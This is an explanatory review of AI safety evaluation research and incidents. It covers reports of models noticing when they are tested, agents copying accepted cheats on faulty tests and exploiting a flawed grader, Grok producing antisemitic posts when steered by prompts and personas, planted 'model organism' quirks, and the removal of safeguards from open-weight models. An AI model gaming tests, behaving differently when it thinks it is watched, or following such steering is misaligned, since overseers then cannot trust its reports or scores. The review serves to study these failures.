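The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model worked about as well overall. The worst error was in predicting how often the model would use the search tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

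Simulations can also miss very rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including even one failure. A service that handles 100 million conversations would have ten on average.

Outside researchers can't see a company's conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to share these conversations in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. Five OpenAI models each wrote new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations, and a judge model checked the replies for 19 kinds of failure, including harassment, hate and extremism.

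The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to choose between similar models. In the tests by Williams and colleagues, predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better only 63.9% of the time. The errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of failure connected with tools and long tasks, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done, as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains little of the work that leads to such failures.

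Another advantage of real conversations is that models seldom mistake them for tests. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations and a similar share of the simulated ones.

A model that can recognize a test when asked won't necessarily think about it unprompted, but GPT-5.2 sometimes does. In two sets of alignment tests, 1.2% and 26.8% of samples included written reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A model that behaves well in such a test may be doing so partly because it recognizes the test. This is probably less of a problem with base models, since nobody has trained them to behave well for an evaluator.

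### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X when users tag it. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and produced many stereotypes about Jews, as NPR reported in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

xAI took Grok offline that day and later published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. According to xAI, the language model itself was not the cause. On the night of July 7, an update to other code had added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt, and they stayed there for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find out which instructions were responsible and identified three. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the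 tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging.

None of these instructions told Grok to be antisemitic, but xAI says they led it to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. The experiments with in-context examples give reason to expect this, because a thread full of hostile posts is a set of hostile examples, and an instruction to match their tone tells the model to imitate them. Anyone who posted in the thread could therefore help steer the reply.

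If xAI's account is right, a few sentences were enough to overcome a deployed model's safety training without changing its weights, and testing the model without those sentences would not have revealed the problem. Grok had similar trouble in May, when it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and taxes. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI blamed an unauthorized prompt change that time too.

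The old instructions may not have been the whole cause in July. On the weekend before the incident, xAI had also changed Grok's published system prompt, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. NPR reported that the posts appeared to stem from this change, and that xAI removed the line on July 8. Outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed, because the two were similar and were made and undone within days of each other. xAI's statement includes no figures from its experiments.

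Grok was trained partly on posts from X, and experts told Czopek that its training material probably also played a role. One phrase in the July posts, "every damn time", comes from an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) cites an observer who said that Grok had already used the phrase hundreds of times. If so, the new instructions may have amplified an existing tendency, and another company's model might have been less affected by them. Giving the same instructions and threads to several models would test this.

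Engadget also reports that some of the Nazi references came without prompting from users. That fits less well with xAI's emphasis on hostile threads, although earlier posts in a thread can influence a reply even if the last question is harmless.

People outside the company also don't know how often Grok wrote such things. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, members of Congress wrote that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. Without knowing how many replies Grok wrote in that hour, we can't tell what share of them repeated the trope.

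In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected almost 1.1 million posts from public threads involving Grok between March and October 2025. They found that users got past Grok's safety training simply by asking it to adopt a persona or mirror a tone. The collection probably underestimates the rate of hostile replies, because many of the worst posts had been deleted.

Users could still get hostile text by asking for it directly after the old instructions were removed. After the incident, a CNN correspondent told the newer Grok 4 to adopt a white nationalist tone, and it produced an antisemitic rant. Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment* says that CNN repeated the experiment several times over a few days, until Grok stopped responding that way. A demonstration on a deployed system can go out of date within a week,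 and outsiders may not know what the company changed.

### Context still moves frontier models

Grok's posts are from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) tested whether context can still get recent models to break a rule. The models worked as agents on programming problems, each with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit a correct program that fails the faulty test, or report the fault.

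Working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' work, which labelled each program as accepted or rejected. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three models:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
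| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because the team instructions included a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and no such sentence. Like the instructions that xAI blamed, the sentence didn't ask for bad behaviour, and its writer could easily have thought it harmless.

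Catching the cheats only partly solved the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that then read it cheated too. Similarly, a filter that keeps a hostile reply from the user may do little good if the reply remains in the text that the model or other agents read next. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected work stops the cheating from spreading.

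Warnings from honest agents helped much more when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if it showed that the system had accepted it.

The results don't apply to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Examples of bad financial advice strongly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro but had no effect on several other models. The ranking of models may depend on the experiment, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

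Cheating on a programming problem is also very different from hostility. The agents had a reason to cheat, since nothing else would pass, and the teammate's code showed them how. An insult in the record would give them neither a reason nor a method. And in most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat.

An experiment at Google DeepMind, which Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 472*, shows that cheating can also spread without a planted example. A group of 100 agents had solved 37 of 71 open mathematical problems in about an hour when one of them found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through the agents' shared library, and 27 minutes later they had used it to pass the other 34. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in under competitive pressure. This was one run, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

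### Planted faults and answer formats

Researchers who want to study a rare fault often train a model to have it. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology. The models fine-tuned on insecure code are an example. But a planted fault may differ from one that develops in ordinary training.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model matters. They gave models with about a billion weights one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They trained 61 models using seven methods. Another 96 models learned the quirks by imitating the answers of models that had them.

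Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then used four tools to try to detect the quirks from the models' internal states. Success depended heavily on the training method, and a method that made one quirk easy to find could make another hard to find. Changing the base model also changed the results.

The most realistic method built the quirk into the data for the model's original preference training and usually produced some of the hardest quirks to find. Quirks learned by imitation were even harder to find. One tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal state, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the models that learned it by imitation.

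These results are a good reason to doubt that a tool that finds a planted fault will also find a natural one. They are only about finding faults, so they don't show that planted faults respond differently to prompts or occur at unrealistic rates. The models were also tiny and their quirks harmless. The tools worked best when they could compare a model with a version that lacked the quirk, an advantage OpenAI's researchers also had when they found the toxic persona feature. If a fault develops gradually throughout training, there may be no version without it to compare.

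Even when the model tested is realistic, the format of the questions can change its safety scores. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times to complete a task. In a related test, removing the multiple-choice options from otherwise identical questions usually changed scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Scores rose by 4.8 points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy.

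Gringras regards this as an effect of measurement, not a change in the models' underlying safety. A program read the multiple-choice answers and a judge model graded the open-ended ones, so the grading changed along with the questions. Counting refusals by keyword would have changed four of five exploratory findings and reversed some of them. Several studies of refusal in base models count phrases such as "I cannot", so their exact rates deserve some caution.

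Two of the scaffolds lowered average safety by only 0.8 points each. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, gives them to several copies of the model and combines their answers. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options in the process, so the copies were answering a different kind of question from the benchmark's.

Individual models also varied widely around the average. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company therefore has to test its product to find out how safe it is, because it can't rely on a general correction to a benchmark score.

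### Repeating old experiments

Hardly anyone has repeated the older prompting experiments on newer models. Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety studies, has proposed doing this whenever a new model comes out. A trusted undergraduate would run a selection of old experiments overnight, at up to about $5,000 per paper, and a more experienced researcher would check the write-up. The group planned to start with one part-time student and papers it had already replicated, since getting someone else's code to work is often the hard part.

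The proposal addresses the objection that the safety reports companies publish with their models already include the most useful tests. It argues that those reports leave out many experiments that don't look like standard evaluations, even cheap ones. That seems right for steering, because a company has an obvious reason to report how often its chatbot writes abuse, but much less reason to report how many hostile examples it takes to change the chatbot's behaviour.

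However, repeating an experiment doesn't always test the same thing. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that newer models may have been trained on the original paper. In a well-known experiment on whether models fake good behaviour, the original scenario now draws suspicious responses from models. The group suggests writing private versions of the most important tests.

Comparing the toxicity of old and new models will also become harder once Perspective API shuts down, because a new study will have to rescore the old models' outputs with whatever classifier it uses for the new ones.

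Fine-tuning experiments are even harder to repeat on the best closed models, because outsiders can train them only as far as their developers allow. Researchers will often have to use open-weight models instead, which may be some months behind.

### When anyone can download the weights

A demonstration on the base version of a closed model doesn't show whether the company's safeguards would have stopped the output. Anyone can download an open-weight model, however, and run it without most of those safeguards, because the system prompt, filters and monitoring are not part of the weights.

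Safety training is part of the weights, but users can undo much of it by fine-tuning the model or removing its refusal direction. Often they don't need to, because the developer has also published the base model.

A base-model demonstration is therefore much closer to a direct test of what a determined user can get. It may understate what that user can get, since they can combine a prompt with fine-tuning and can start from the instruction-tuned version, which follows requests better. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should test the model both in its normal state and with its safeguards deliberately removed.

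For open models, whether a failure is possible also matters more relative to how often it happens. The developer doesn't see most of the conversations, so it can't easily check a predicted failure rate against the real one. It also can't correct a mistake everywhere. xAI could take Grok offline within a day, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. If one person with bad intentions is enough to cause serious harm, it isn't very reassuring that most users would never see the output.

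How often a model produces harmful output still matters for the many people who use an open model without modifying it, or through a company that adds its own filters. For them, safety training makes such output less common, so a demonstration on the base model overstates the risk.

Removing safeguards matters more for some outputs than for others. People have been able to download base models that write convincing insults since GPT-2 was released, so another such model adds little to the supply of abuse. But a newer model may give dangerous technical advice that older ones couldn't. A demonstration of that kind of harm needs to show that the advice is correct and that the user couldn't easily have got it elsewhere.
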